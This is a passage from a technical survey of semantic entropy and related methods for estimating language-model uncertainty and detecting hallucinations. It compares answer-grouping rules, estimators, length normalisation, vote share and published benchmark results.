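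A coarser rule can lower the entropy or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Take two groups with positive probabilities $p$ and $q$. Separately they contribute $-p\ln p - q\ln q$ to the entropy, and together they contribute $-(p+q)\ln(p+q)$. Merging them therefore reduces the entropy by

$$-p\ln p - q\ln q + (p+q)\ln(p+q) = p\ln\frac{p+q}{p} + q\ln\frac{p+q}{q}$$

Both fractions are greater than 1, so both logarithms are positive and the entropy falls. If one of the groups has probability 0, the entropy stays the same. The other groups keep their contributions, and a series of such merges can produce any coarser grouping, which proves the general claim. In the example, merging "Graz" (0.4) with "Graz, Austria" (0.2) lowers the entropy by 0.4 ln 1.5 + 0.2 ln 3, or 0.38 nats, from 1.47 to 1.09.

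A grouping rule that merges different answers makes a model look too certain, and one that separates paraphrases makes it look too uncertain. McCabe and colleagues showed that entropy estimates from ten answers are too low on average, but they caution that false splits could push the final score up. The two errors may even cancel, which would make the average entropy correct despite both.

A rule that counts paraphrases as different answers, even consistently, can distort comparisons between questions. If one question invites long answers and another invites single names, the rule will make the model seem more uncertain about the first, even if all its answers to each question state the same fact.

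### Partial, hedged and missing answers

Entropy applies to mutually exclusive outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues note that most machine-learning systems have such outputs. For example, an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. Answers in ordinary language, however, often aren't mutually exclusive. "Graz" and "Austria" can both be true, but the entailment algorithm puts them in different groups, and the entropy formula then treats them as if only one could be true.

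We could instead merge the one answer "Austria" with "Graz", which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. Dividing it between Graz and Vienna in proportion to their counts gives 0.83, and leaving it out gives 0.85. Each choice assumes something different about which city the model would have named if it had been more specific, and the answer doesn't show which assumption is right. Vague answers also raise the transitivity problem again, because "around 1900" may match both "1898" and "1902", which don't match each other.

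Hedged answers are also hard to group. If a rule groups "probably Graz" with "Graz", the hedge has no effect on the score, but if the rule separates them, the hedge counts as disagreement about the city. Under either rule, a model that answers "probably Graz" ten times gets an entropy of 0, although every answer expresses doubt.

The entropy is also 0 when a model always declines to answer, because ten replies of "I'm not sure" form one group, just as ten matching confident answers would. Suppose a model is asked where a person was born and replies "I'm not sure" nine times and "Graz" once. Keeping the refusals gives an entropy of only 0.33 nats, and removing them leaves a single answer with a vote share of 100%. Both scores make the model look fairly sure of something, but they provide little information about where the person was born.

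Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compared models' responses to harmful requests, which safety training teaches models to refuse, with their responses to ordinary instructions. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the standard model's average entropy at the first answer token was 0.02 on harmful requests and 0.69 on ordinary ones. These refusals reflect a policy on what to say, not ignorance, but they show that low entropy can mean a model is set on refusing to answer.

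Dixon's method puts replies that are ambiguous, irrelevant or outside the listed states into a separate category. It reports the probability of that category, then rescales the rest. If the states are cities, "Austria" and "I'm not sure" go into the separate category, which has a share of 0.2. Graz has six of the remaining eight answers. The rescaled share is conditional on the model naming a city, so it's important to report the 0.2 next to it.

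| How the ten answers are grouped | Group sizes | Largest share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By exact string | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 1.47 |
| By city, with "Austria" and "I'm not sure" as groups | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| By city, with those two answers set aside | 6, 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| By country, with "I'm not sure" as a group | 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

### Embeddings and language-model judges

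Sentence embeddings are the main alternative to entailment. An encoder network turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, measures how alike the answers are. This takes much less compute, since the encoder processes each answer once instead of every pair of answers. But *HEDGE*, which tries both approaches, notes that embeddings don't represent contradiction explicitly.

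Embedding scores also tend to be higher when answers share words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) compared an embedding score with a language-model judge's score in a task where one model had to guess a topic. The judge gave the guess "Pythia" a 5 when the topic was the Oracle of Delphi, while the embedding score was 2.73. The judge gave "Halo" a 1 when the topic was the halo effect in marketing, while the embedding score was 3.54.

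Embedding methods also need a threshold for how close two answers must be. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) grouped answers in five languages. They set the threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.75 after native speakers had evaluated the groupings, without input from the answering model.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) let the data determine the number of groups in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*. Their method divides the embedded answers into two groups, then three, and so on. It rejects any division with a group that is too loose, and chooses among the rest by weighing how compact the groups are against how far apart they lie. Each group is centred on a real answer, which a person can read to see what the group stands for. The resulting entropy had the best or joint best AUROC of the methods they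 compared in 15 of 20 combinations of models and question sets, but many of the differences were small. On trivia questions with the Falcon 7B model, the AUROC was 0.796 against 0.791 for entailment, with a margin of error of 0.02 on each.

As described, the method allows a single group only when all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten answers that all name Graz would therefore form at least two groups if some also included "Austria". The method has two settings, one for how loose a group can be and one for when to stop adding groups. The researchers chose the values that gave the highest AUROC in cross-validation, and choosing them this way requires knowing which answers were right. The average looseness limit was 0.11 for Falcon and 0.23 for the chat version of Llama 2, so two answers could count as the same for one model and as different for the other.

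Neither entailment nor the embedding method is better on every task. Manchingal and colleagues tested both with Gemma 2 9B and gave the embedding method its most favourable threshold. On conversational questions about a passage, entailment did better, with an AUROC of 0.709 against 0.646. On multiple-choice science questions, the embedding method reached 0.668, while entailment was close to guessing at 0.535.

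A general language model can also act as the judge. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) used one to compare answers with reference answers, because a measure of word overlap would give no credit to "The early Polish state" when the reference was "Poland". The judge had four billion parameters, and its accuracy differed by 1.4% on average from that of a 235-billion-parameter version. The smaller judge was usually stricter, rejecting less obvious rewordings. If used to group samples, a stricter judge would create more groups and a higher entropy, so the judge's size can affect how uncertain the model under study appears.

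Other methods score how similar the answers are to each other without sorting them into groups. This removes the need for transitivity, but a researcher still has to choose how to measure similarity.

### A comparison rule trained on right and wrong answers

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the comparison rule matters more than the formula that turns the comparisons into a score. Farquhar and colleagues had found that switching between existing rules made little difference. Hoche and colleagues' explanation is that none of those rules suited the task. They built four sets of answer pairs to show how the rules fail, and later scored the same pairs with a rule of their own:

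| Existing rule | Pairs of answers | Correct verdict | Existing rule's mean score | Trained rule's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Different | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Answering model's internal activity at the last token | A right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | Different | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Entailment model | The shortest and the longest correct answer | Same | 0.29 | 0.80 |
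| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Same | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The sentence encoder, for example, gave a similarity score of 0.91 to two sentences that differed only in whether they named Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The same encoder averaged 0.36 on pairs of a correct sentence and a bare reference answer, so no threshold could accept a typical pair of this kind and still reject pairs like the Darwin and Wallace sentences.

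Hoche and colleagues attribute the entailment model's score of 0.29 to extra detail in the long answers. For example, the short answer "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail that Darwin published the book in 1859. Extra detail can't be the whole explanation, because the score averages both directions and would be at least 0.5 if the model reliably recognised that the long answer entails the short one. The model must often miss this easier direction too, possibly because many short answers are bare names and not sentences.

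Their replacement is a sentence encoder that reads the question together with each answer. To train it, they drew ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of a right answer $a$, another right answer $r$ and a wrong answer $w$ to the same question. If $s$ is the cosine similarity, the training minimises

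$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,w) - s(a,r) + 0.2\big)$$

This penalty is zero when the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between the right and wrong answers by at least 0.2. Because the wrong answer usually shares the topic and much of the wording, the encoder has to pick up the fact that differs. Training with wrong answers taken from other questions lowered the mean AUROC from 0.759 to 0.705. Training on pairs of right answers alone gave 0.650, which was worse than no training.

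Hoche and colleagues put the new rule into seven existing uncertainty scores and tested each on 18 combinations of models and question sets, including questions about images. It improved the AUROC in 120 of the 126 cases. The best score with the new rule had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the best score without it. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The comparisons for one question took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second.

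Part of the gain may come from the length of the models' answers. The prompts set no limit on length, and long answers are harder to compare by entailment. Semantic entropy with the entailment rule averaged only 0.577 on trivia questions. In Raveendran and colleagues' tests, which asked for the briefest possible answers, the same kind of score reached 0.79 with Falcon and 0.78 with Llama 2. The models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

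A larger concern is that the rule was trained using correctness labels, and the score built on it is then used to predict errors. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives a label as input and learns which answers agree, not which are true. As evidence, they report that "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France" have a similarity of 0.980, against 0.975 for the same two sentences about Paris. But the Madrid sentences contain the same words in a different order, so a rule that only counted shared words would also pass this test.

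Training also never compares two wrong answers, so it does not determine how far apart "Madrid" and "Rome" should be, or how close together two long, differently worded answers naming Madrid should be. If the encoder scattered wrong answers more widely than right ones, entropy would rise on questions that a model gets wrong, even when the model repeats the same error every time. The AUROC would then improve even though the rule had become worse at recognising agreement. The gains carried over to new questions and to models not used in training, so the encoder did not simply memorise the right answers, but it could still have learned general signs of a wrong answer. Measuring its similarity scores on a large set of answer pairs that make the same error in different words would help show whether it did.

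### Whose groups they are

Dixon stresses that a language model doesn't specify which strings mean the same thing, and that two defensible ways of grouping them can give different distributions from the same output. Grouping by exact string is the only method that comes directly from the output, but it is too fine. If a model sometimes adds the country when it names a person's birthplace, that doesn't show it is unsure where the person was born.

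A natural reply is that the question fixes the right level of detail. The user asked for a city, so answers that name the same city are the same answer. Grouping by country measures uncertainty about a different question. The two results are compatible, since a person can be 60% sure of the city and 90% sure of the country. The 1.09 nats of entropy for the city equal the 0.33 nats for the country plus 0.76 nats for how the answers divide within Austria. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the model's one true partition, because the model can have a credence about each question.

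This reply works well for the choice between city and country, but less well when the question is vague. Someone who asks "Where was she born?" could want a hospital, a city or a country. "Poland" and "the early Polish state" may be the same answer to a question about who won a medieval battle, but not to one about when a state came into existence.

Even when a question makes clear that answers should be grouped by city, it doesn't determine which names the answering model treats as names of the same city. Suppose that in ten samples a model answers "Leningrad" three times and "Saint Petersburg" three times. A well-informed judge merges these answers, because both names refer to one city, and reports a share of 0.6. But the answering model may not connect the two names. If it denied that someone born in Leningrad was born in Saint Petersburg, it would be odd to attribute to it a credence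 of 0.6 in a single proposition, since it treats the two answers as different propositions. The merged share would depend on a fact that the judge's network encodes and the answering model's doesn't. Conversely, a weak judge can merge two places that the answering model consistently tells apart.

Using the answering model as its own judge reduces this problem. Manchingal and colleagues fine-tune five slightly different copies of a model and ask each copy whether two answers to the question are the same. They merge two answers only if all five copies give "yes" a probability of at least one half. They also report a coarser grouping, which chains together any answers that at least one copy classifies as the same. Because the coarser grouping only merges groups from the stricter one, its entropy can't be higher. The gap between the two entropies would therefore show how much the measured uncertainty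 depends on unsettled judgements of meaning. The method still depends on choices made outside the model, including the number of copies and the requirement that they all agree. It also assumes that the probability of "yes" shows which answers the model treats as the same, which is close to the assumption under examination.

A high AUROC doesn't show that a grouping rule matches the distinctions the model makes, especially when researchers used the correctness of answers to choose the rule's settings, as Raveendran and colleagues did, or to train it, as Hoche and colleagues did. Follow-up questions would give more direct evidence. If a model reasons the same way after "Leningrad" as after "Saint Petersburg", naming the same country and river and giving the same answer about whether the person was born in Russia, that is some reason to count the two as one answer for that model. If its follow-up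 answers differ, a judge that merges the names corrects the model's mistake about geography before measuring its uncertainty.

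## From groups of answers to one score

After grouping the answers, a researcher computes a score from the groups. The choice of score determines what it could mean, and only some scores could be a credence in a particular answer.

### Two ways to estimate semantic entropy

Semantic entropy starts from the probability of each meaning. Let $x$ be the question, $s$ a possible answer and $c$ a group of answers with the same meaning. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the groups:

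$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x) \qquad\qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

The exact formula needs the probability of every possible answer, so Farquhar and colleagues give two ways to estimate semantic entropy from a sample. The first adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The second, discrete semantic entropy, is the count-based method they used for GPT-4, which needs only the share of samples in each group.

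Suppose the model's probabilities in the birthplace example are 0.40 for "Graz", 0.20 for "Graz, Austria", 0.15 for "Vienna", 0.05 for "Austria" and 0.02 for "I'm not sure". The remaining 0.18 belongs to answers that did not come up in the ten draws. Adding the probabilities within each group and dividing by their total, 0.82, gives 0.73, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.80 nats. Counting the draws in each group instead gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.09 nats. The first estimate depends on which answers came up, but not on how often. Both estimates ignore answers that never came up, and the gap between them shrinks as the sample grows.

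The first method works only if it adds each distinct answer once. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a sum over samples, so an answer drawn four times is added four times. A probable answer therefore gets extra weight from being drawn more often, on top of its higher probability. With many samples, each answer's weight becomes proportional to the square of its probability, which is the same as sharpening the distribution over whole answers with a temperature of 0.5. In the example, the weight of Graz rises to 0.84 and the entropy falls to 0.53.

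### An average over groups

The 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy gives a different estimator:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of groups found. Kuhn and colleagues describe this formula as an unbiased estimator of the entropy, but it is biased because it includes each group only once, however many answers the group contains. It would be unbiased if each term came from a separate draw, so that a group with six of the ten answers appeared six times in the average. Aichberger and colleagues identified this error and found the same formula in the code that Kuhn and colleagues used.

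The error can reverse the ranking of two questions. For two groups with probabilities of 0.5 each, the formula gives 0.69, which is correct. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 1.20, although the entropy is only 0.33. When the group probabilities add up to 1, the formula equals

$$\ln |C| + D(u \,\|\, p)$$

where $D(u \,\|\, p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the groups are from an even split $u$. It is never negative, so the result is never below $\ln |C|$, the highest entropy that this number of groups can have. For a fixed number of groups, the result rises as the answers concentrate in one of them. The birthplace shares give 1.68, although four groups can have an entropy of at most 1.39.

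The formula could still predict errors because it tends to rise with the number of groups. Kuhn and colleagues found that the number of groups alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia questions, compared with 0.83 for their full score. The 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues weights each group's logarithm by the group's probability, as in the definition of entropy.

Aichberger and colleagues compared the 2023 formula with a corrected one on a model with 30 billion parameters. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831 on trivia questions, and from 0.438 to 0.864 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often invite popular misconceptions. They also report better results when they rescaled the probabilities outside the logarithm but not inside it. If $P$ is the total probability of the sampled answers and $q_i$ is a group's rescaled probability, this version equals

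$$-\sum_i q_i \ln (q_i P) = H(q) - \ln P$$

The extra term, $-\ln P$, grows as the sampled answers cover less of the answer distribution. In the birthplace example, it adds 0.20 to the entropy of 0.80. This term may itself help detect errors, so some of the improvement may not come from estimating entropy more accurately.

### Length normalisation

Long answers have low probabilities because every token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. To stop length from dominating the estimate, researchers often replace an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For an answer of $N$ tokens, this is

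$$\bar{p}(s \mid x) = p(s \mid x)^{1/N}$$

Kuhn and colleagues interpret this step as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They think the assumption is reasonable for some tasks but not others, and acknowledge that the method has little theoretical justification. The method made a large difference on questions about a passage, where answers varied in length, but none on trivia questions with short answers.

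Length normalisation can change which answer has the higher score. "Graz" has a probability of 0.4 and two tokens, counting the end token, so its normalised score is $0.4^{1/2}$, or 0.63. "Graz, Austria" has a probability of 0.2 and four tokens, so its score is $0.2^{1/4}$, or 0.67. The longer answer scores higher, although the model produces it half as often. The two scores also add to 1.30, which is impossible for the probabilities of two different outputs. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group totals partly to avoid such sums.

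Rescaling scores to add up to 1 can remove a lot of information, as an example from Aichberger and colleagues shows. They list normalised scores for six different dates for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The scores are 0.793 for 4 July 1776 and 0.656, 0.623, 0.570, 0.544 and 0.517 for the others, a total of 3.70. Rescaling gives 4 July only 0.21 and an entropy of 1.78 nats, almost the maximum of 1.79 for six groups. But they had generated the other dates deliberately, and in five ordinary samples the model answered 4 July every time.

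Taking the $N$th root flattens the distribution over whole answers in the same way as a temperature of $N$. If the two highest-scoring sentences were each 14 tokens long, the model would be about 14 times as likely to produce the first as the second, but their normalised scores differ by a factor of only 1.2. The equivalent temperature depends on the length of each answer, so no single temperature would reproduce the result.

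Rescaled scores add up to 1, but they still aren't the probabilities with which the model produces each meaning, so a researcher can't support a claim about the model's credence by saying that they are. Counting avoids this problem because each answer adds one to its group, whatever its length. Farquhar and colleagues note that the count-based estimate approaches the score-based estimate as the sample grows, but in general this holds only without length normalisation.

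### From voting to confidence

Vote share became a measure of confidence almost by accident. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) wanted to improve models' answers to reasoning problems. Researchers had been prompting models to write out their reasoning, taking the most probable token at each step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 reasoned answers to each problem and took the most common final answer.

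One of Wang and colleagues' problems asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the model chose the most probable token at each step, it gave 40 miles as the distance. Two sampled lines of reasoning reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the answer more than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

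Counting votes already weights each line of reasoning by its probability, because the model produces probable lines more often. When Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability of the whole text, accuracy on GSM8K was only 59.9%, probably because this counted probability twice. The probabilities of long texts can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few texts may determine the result. With length-normalised weights, accuracy was 74.1%, because the weights were so similar that the result was nearly a plain vote.

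The similar weights suggest that the model's probabilities for individual solutions did little to separate right ones from wrong ones, so most of the information came from comparing final answers. Wang and colleagues also noticed that on GSM8K, the more samples agreed with the winning answer, the more often that answer was correct, and they suggested using this agreement as an "uncertainty estimate". But a strong correlation doesn't show that answers with a 60% vote share are right 60% of the time. The PaLM samples were also drawn at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most probable tokens, so the vote shares differ from those the model would produce without these settings.

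### Partial similarity and raw logits

Semantic entropy treats any two groups as equally different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their score replaces the groups with degrees of similarity:

1. An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.
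2. The sum of the two scores sets the strength of the link between the answers in a graph.
3. A formula called the heat kernel turns the links into a table of similarities. It is $e^{-tL}$, where the matrix $L$ describes the graph and $t$ controls how far similarity spreads from one answer to the next.
4. The table is rescaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The score, called the von Neumann entropy, is the Shannon entropy of the table's eigenvalues.

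Two answers with similarity $\sigma$ give the eigenvalues $(1+\sigma)/2$ and $(1-\sigma)/2$. The score is 0.69 nats if the answers have nothing in common, 0.56 if their similarity is 0.5, and 0 if they mean the same thing. If similarity is always 0 or 1 and the groups are consistent, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares and the score equals discrete semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable table of similarities can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping.

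The method accounts for partial agreement, but answers it treats as similar can still be incompatible. "Graz" and "Vienna" contradict each other, so they have no direct link. But each entails "Austria", and the reverse direction is neutral, so each has a link of strength 1.5 to "Austria". With only these three answers and $t = 1$, the heat kernel gives "Graz" and "Vienna" a similarity of 0.50, because similarity spreads through "Austria". This lowers the score even though the two cities are incompatible answers.

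The eigenvalues also no longer belong to individual answers. For two answers with a similarity of 0.5, the larger eigenvalue is 0.75, but it corresponds to an equal mixture of both, so it can't be interpreted as a 75% credence in either one.

Another limitation is that semantic entropy is 0 for every question whose samples all fall into one group, so it can't rank those questions. To address this, Ma and colleagues proposed semantic energy, a score that uses the logits, the numbers that the softmax function converts into probabilities. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11, so the probabilities don't reflect the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues argue that this level tends to be higher when a model has had enough relevant training.

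Semantic energy averages the logits of the tokens in each answer, adds up these averages within a group, divides by the total number of samples and reverses the sign. The result is the group's share of the answers times its average logit, with a minus sign, so a lower score means less uncertainty. A group with 60% of the answers and an average logit of 20 scores −12, as does a group with all the answers and an average logit of 12. On questions where all samples fell into one group, semantic energy had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 in four tests, while the AUROC of semantic entropy was necessarily 0.5.

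The overall level of the logits may be a useful sign of familiarity, but it isn't a probability. Adding the same constant to every logit would change the semantic energy without changing how the model answers. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly determine the logits' overall level. A semantic energy of −12 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular degree of confidence.

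### When the scores disagree

Entropy and vote share can rank the same two questions in opposite orders. Suppose that a model's answers to one question split evenly between two groups, while its answers to another fall into groups with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy makes the second question more uncertain, and vote share makes the first more uncertain:

| Shares of the groups | Largest share | Entropy (nats) | Entropy as a fraction of its maximum for that number of groups |
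|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

The last row shows the second question with its three small groups merged. The leading answer is as common as before, but the entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.61, and the two scores now give the same ranking. Entropy therefore depends on how the less common answers are divided into groups, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the leading answer. Dividing by the maximum entropy also reverses the original ranking, so even two versions of entropy can rank the same questions differently.

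The better score depends on its use. If the shares were accurate probabilities, a user who accepted the most common answer would be right 50% of the time on the first question and 70% on the second, so vote share would be the better guide for that user. Entropy would better suit an investigator who had to identify the right answer among all the candidates, since it reflects how much information that would take.

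The two scores also measure different things. Xia and colleagues distinguish a model's uncertainty about a question, which entropy measures, from its confidence in one particular answer. If one model gives Graz a share of 0.9 and Vienna 0.1, and another gives Graz 0.1 and Vienna 0.9, both have an entropy of 0.33 nats, although they favour different cities. A credence is always in some proposition, and entropy doesn't specify one. Entropy can also exceed 1, the maximum for a credence.

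A group's share at least has the form of a credence. The share of 0.6 for Graz belongs to the proposition that the person was born in Graz, lies between 0 and 1, and adds up to 1 with the shares of the other groups. Shares can also be checked for calibration. Kuhn and colleagues avoided such checks because calibration requires the total probability of every way to phrase the right answer, which they considered intractable. The group's share of the samples estimates this total.

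A group's share of the answers is not a credence just because it lies between 0 and 1, since the fraction of a city's cars that are red also lies between 0 and 1. The "I'm not sure" group doesn't correspond to a possible birthplace, so its share of 0.1 is the frequency of that reply, not a degree of belief in a rival answer. If the other groups' shares are credences, entropy can summarise how spread out they are.

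### Uncertainty from the question and from the model

Suppose someone asks a model to name any city in Austria, and it answers "Graz" six times, "Vienna" twice, "Linz" once and "Salzburg" once. The shares and the entropy of 1.09 nats are the same as in the birthplace example. But every answer is correct, so the spread doesn't suggest the model lacks knowledge.

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question or the data, and epistemic when it comes from the model's limited knowledge. Xia and colleagues list vague prompts and questions with several valid answers as sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Unfamiliar topics are a source of epistemic uncertainty, which better training can reduce.

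Aichberger and colleagues express the split mathematically. Let $w$ be the parameters of the model in use, and let $\tilde{w}$ stand for other parameter settings, weighted by how plausible they are given the training data. The total uncertainty about the meaning $c$ is then

$$\underbrace{H\big(p(c \mid x, w)\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{E_{\tilde{w}}\Big[D\big(p(c \mid x, w) \,\|\, p(c \mid x, \tilde{w})\big)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

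The first term is the semantic entropy of the model in use. The second measures how far that model's answer distribution is from those of the other plausible models.

Suppose the model in use splits evenly between Graz and Vienna. If all the other plausible models do the same, the epistemic term is 0. If half of them give Graz a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the term is 0.51 nats. The model in use has the same answer distribution in both cases, so no number of samples from it could distinguish them. Estimating the epistemic term requires information about other models that the training data could have produced. Kuhn and colleagues chose not to estimate it because doing so is difficult and expensive for very large models.

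Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Aichberger and colleagues identify it with the aleatoric term, and Ma and colleagues also argue that it misses epistemic uncertainty. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) instead proposes taking token meanings into account to isolate epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and neither do Nikitin and colleagues, who note that both contribute to errors.

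Part of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. With the model's parameters fixed, the variation between its answers comes from random draws, so the formula puts it in the aleatoric term. That variation may still result from a lack of knowledge, because a person has only one birthplace and a model that had learned it reliably would probably name it almost every time. Comparing meanings can remove differences in wording, but it can't isolate this lack of knowledge, because answers that name different Austrian cities also differ in meaning.

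A researcher who knows that a question has only one right answer can interpret the spread more easily, but that knowledge has to come from outside the samples. For an ambiguous question, one method that Xia and colleagues describe generates several clarified versions and has the model answer each one. If the answers vary between versions but agree within each, the ambiguity probably caused the original spread. If they still vary within a version, the model may lack the knowledge to answer, or the version may still allow more than one correct answer.

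## Which errors the score catches and which it misses

Researchers mostly use semantic entropy to predict a model's errors, whichever kind of uncertainty it measures. The main evidence that it can predict them comes from the 2024 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. Later tests on newer models have clarified which errors it misses.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five sets, on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, questions people had typed into Google, and school mathematics. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once at a temperature of 0.1 and ten times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 compared the low-temperature answer with a reference answer to decide whether it was right, and the researchers calculated the entropy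 from the other ten answers.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy without grouping by meaning reached 0.691. Showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether its main answer was true reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity, with examples of right and wrong answers, reached 0.687. Semantic entropy needed no such examples, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

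The researchers also tested longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people about whom little is available online, and the researchers split these into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. A model turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers did not simply regenerate each sentence, because a new sentence might cover the person's family where the old one covered their job. The claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set its uncertainty to the maximum, so that matching refusals did not count as certainty. The score again had a higher AUROC than the alternatives they tried.

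Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is right, and at other times KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They did not design it for mistakes that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, false statements that training rewarded, or systematic failures of reasoning. Because their tests counted errors of every kind, they regard the results as a lower bound on how well the score detects confabulations.

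They also infer that confabulations were a main category of error, because the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error but still did worse. This inference is weak, because the classifier had only 400 training examples from each question set and may have done worse for that reason.

### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose the person in the birthplace example was born in Graz, but a model answers "Vienna" all ten times. The entropy is 0 and the vote share is 100%, the same as if the model had answered "Graz" all ten times. Any formula that uses only the group sizes gives both cases the same score.

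Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. When a model's most probable answer to a question was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and counted the error as consistent if all 16 meant the same. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones or slightly more.

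With three of these models and one from the Mistral family, they then tested how well existing methods detect each kind of error. When all the errors were inconsistent, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. When all were consistent, it had 0.36 to 0.54. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition. If the score comes from the same 15 answers, every consistent error has an entropy of 0 and can't rank as more uncertain than any right answer, so the AUROC is at most 0.5. (Two of the eight figures are slightly higher, so the researchers probably used different samples or a formula that isn't exactly 0 in these cases.)

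Methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on consistent errors, which doesn't follow from the definition of a consistent error. When the method was to ask the model whether its answer was true, AUROC fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75. For classifiers that used the model's internal activity, it fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Consistent errors therefore resemble right answers in other ways too, although the classifiers could still often tell them apart.

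These results help to explain why semantic entropy can become less useful as models improve. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is a weighted average of the values for each kind. If a fraction $c$ of the errors are consistent,

$$A = (1-c)\,A_{\text{inconsistent}} + c\,A_{\text{consistent}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for consistent ones. If a model with these values makes 100 errors and 10 are consistent, the overall AUROC is 0.84. If a better model with the same values makes only 20 errors but 10 are still consistent, the overall AUROC falls to 0.67, so the score is worse at detecting the better model's errors.

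### How common consistent errors are

The number of consistent errors depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model's answer depends on a single token. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the wrong token with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, so there is a 21% chance that 15 draws all give the wrong answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong token rises to 0.988, and the chance of 15 wrong answers rises to 83%. Counts from studies with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

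Ma and colleagues measured how often unanimous answers are wrong. When all the sampled answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 8B had the same meaning, they were wrong on 44% of Chinese factual questions and 25% of English trivia questions. For Baidu's ERNIE 21B, the figures were 23% and 14%. Over all questions, including those where the sampled answers disagreed, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77.

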